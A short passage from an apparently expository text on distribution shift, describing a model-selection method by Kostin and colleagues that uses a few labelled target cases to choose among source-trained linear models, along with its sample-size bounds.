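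A few labelled target cases allow a more direct approach. Kostin and colleagues train one linear model on the source for each candidate set of features, then use the target labels to choose among the models or combine them. If the best candidate's average squared error in the target is lower than every other candidate's by at least Δ, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to log(number of candidates)/Δ. This result also requires enough source data and a limited shift in the features. In the example above, Δ is 0.136, and 50 labelled target cases would be enough to choose X₁ over the pair more than 99% of the time.

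If none of the candidates predicts well, their procedure falls back on a model trained only on the target labels. They also prove that no method can manage with many fewer target labels. Even with only two candidates and unlimited source data, no method can reliably choose the better one when the candidates' errors differ by much less than one divided by the number of target labels.
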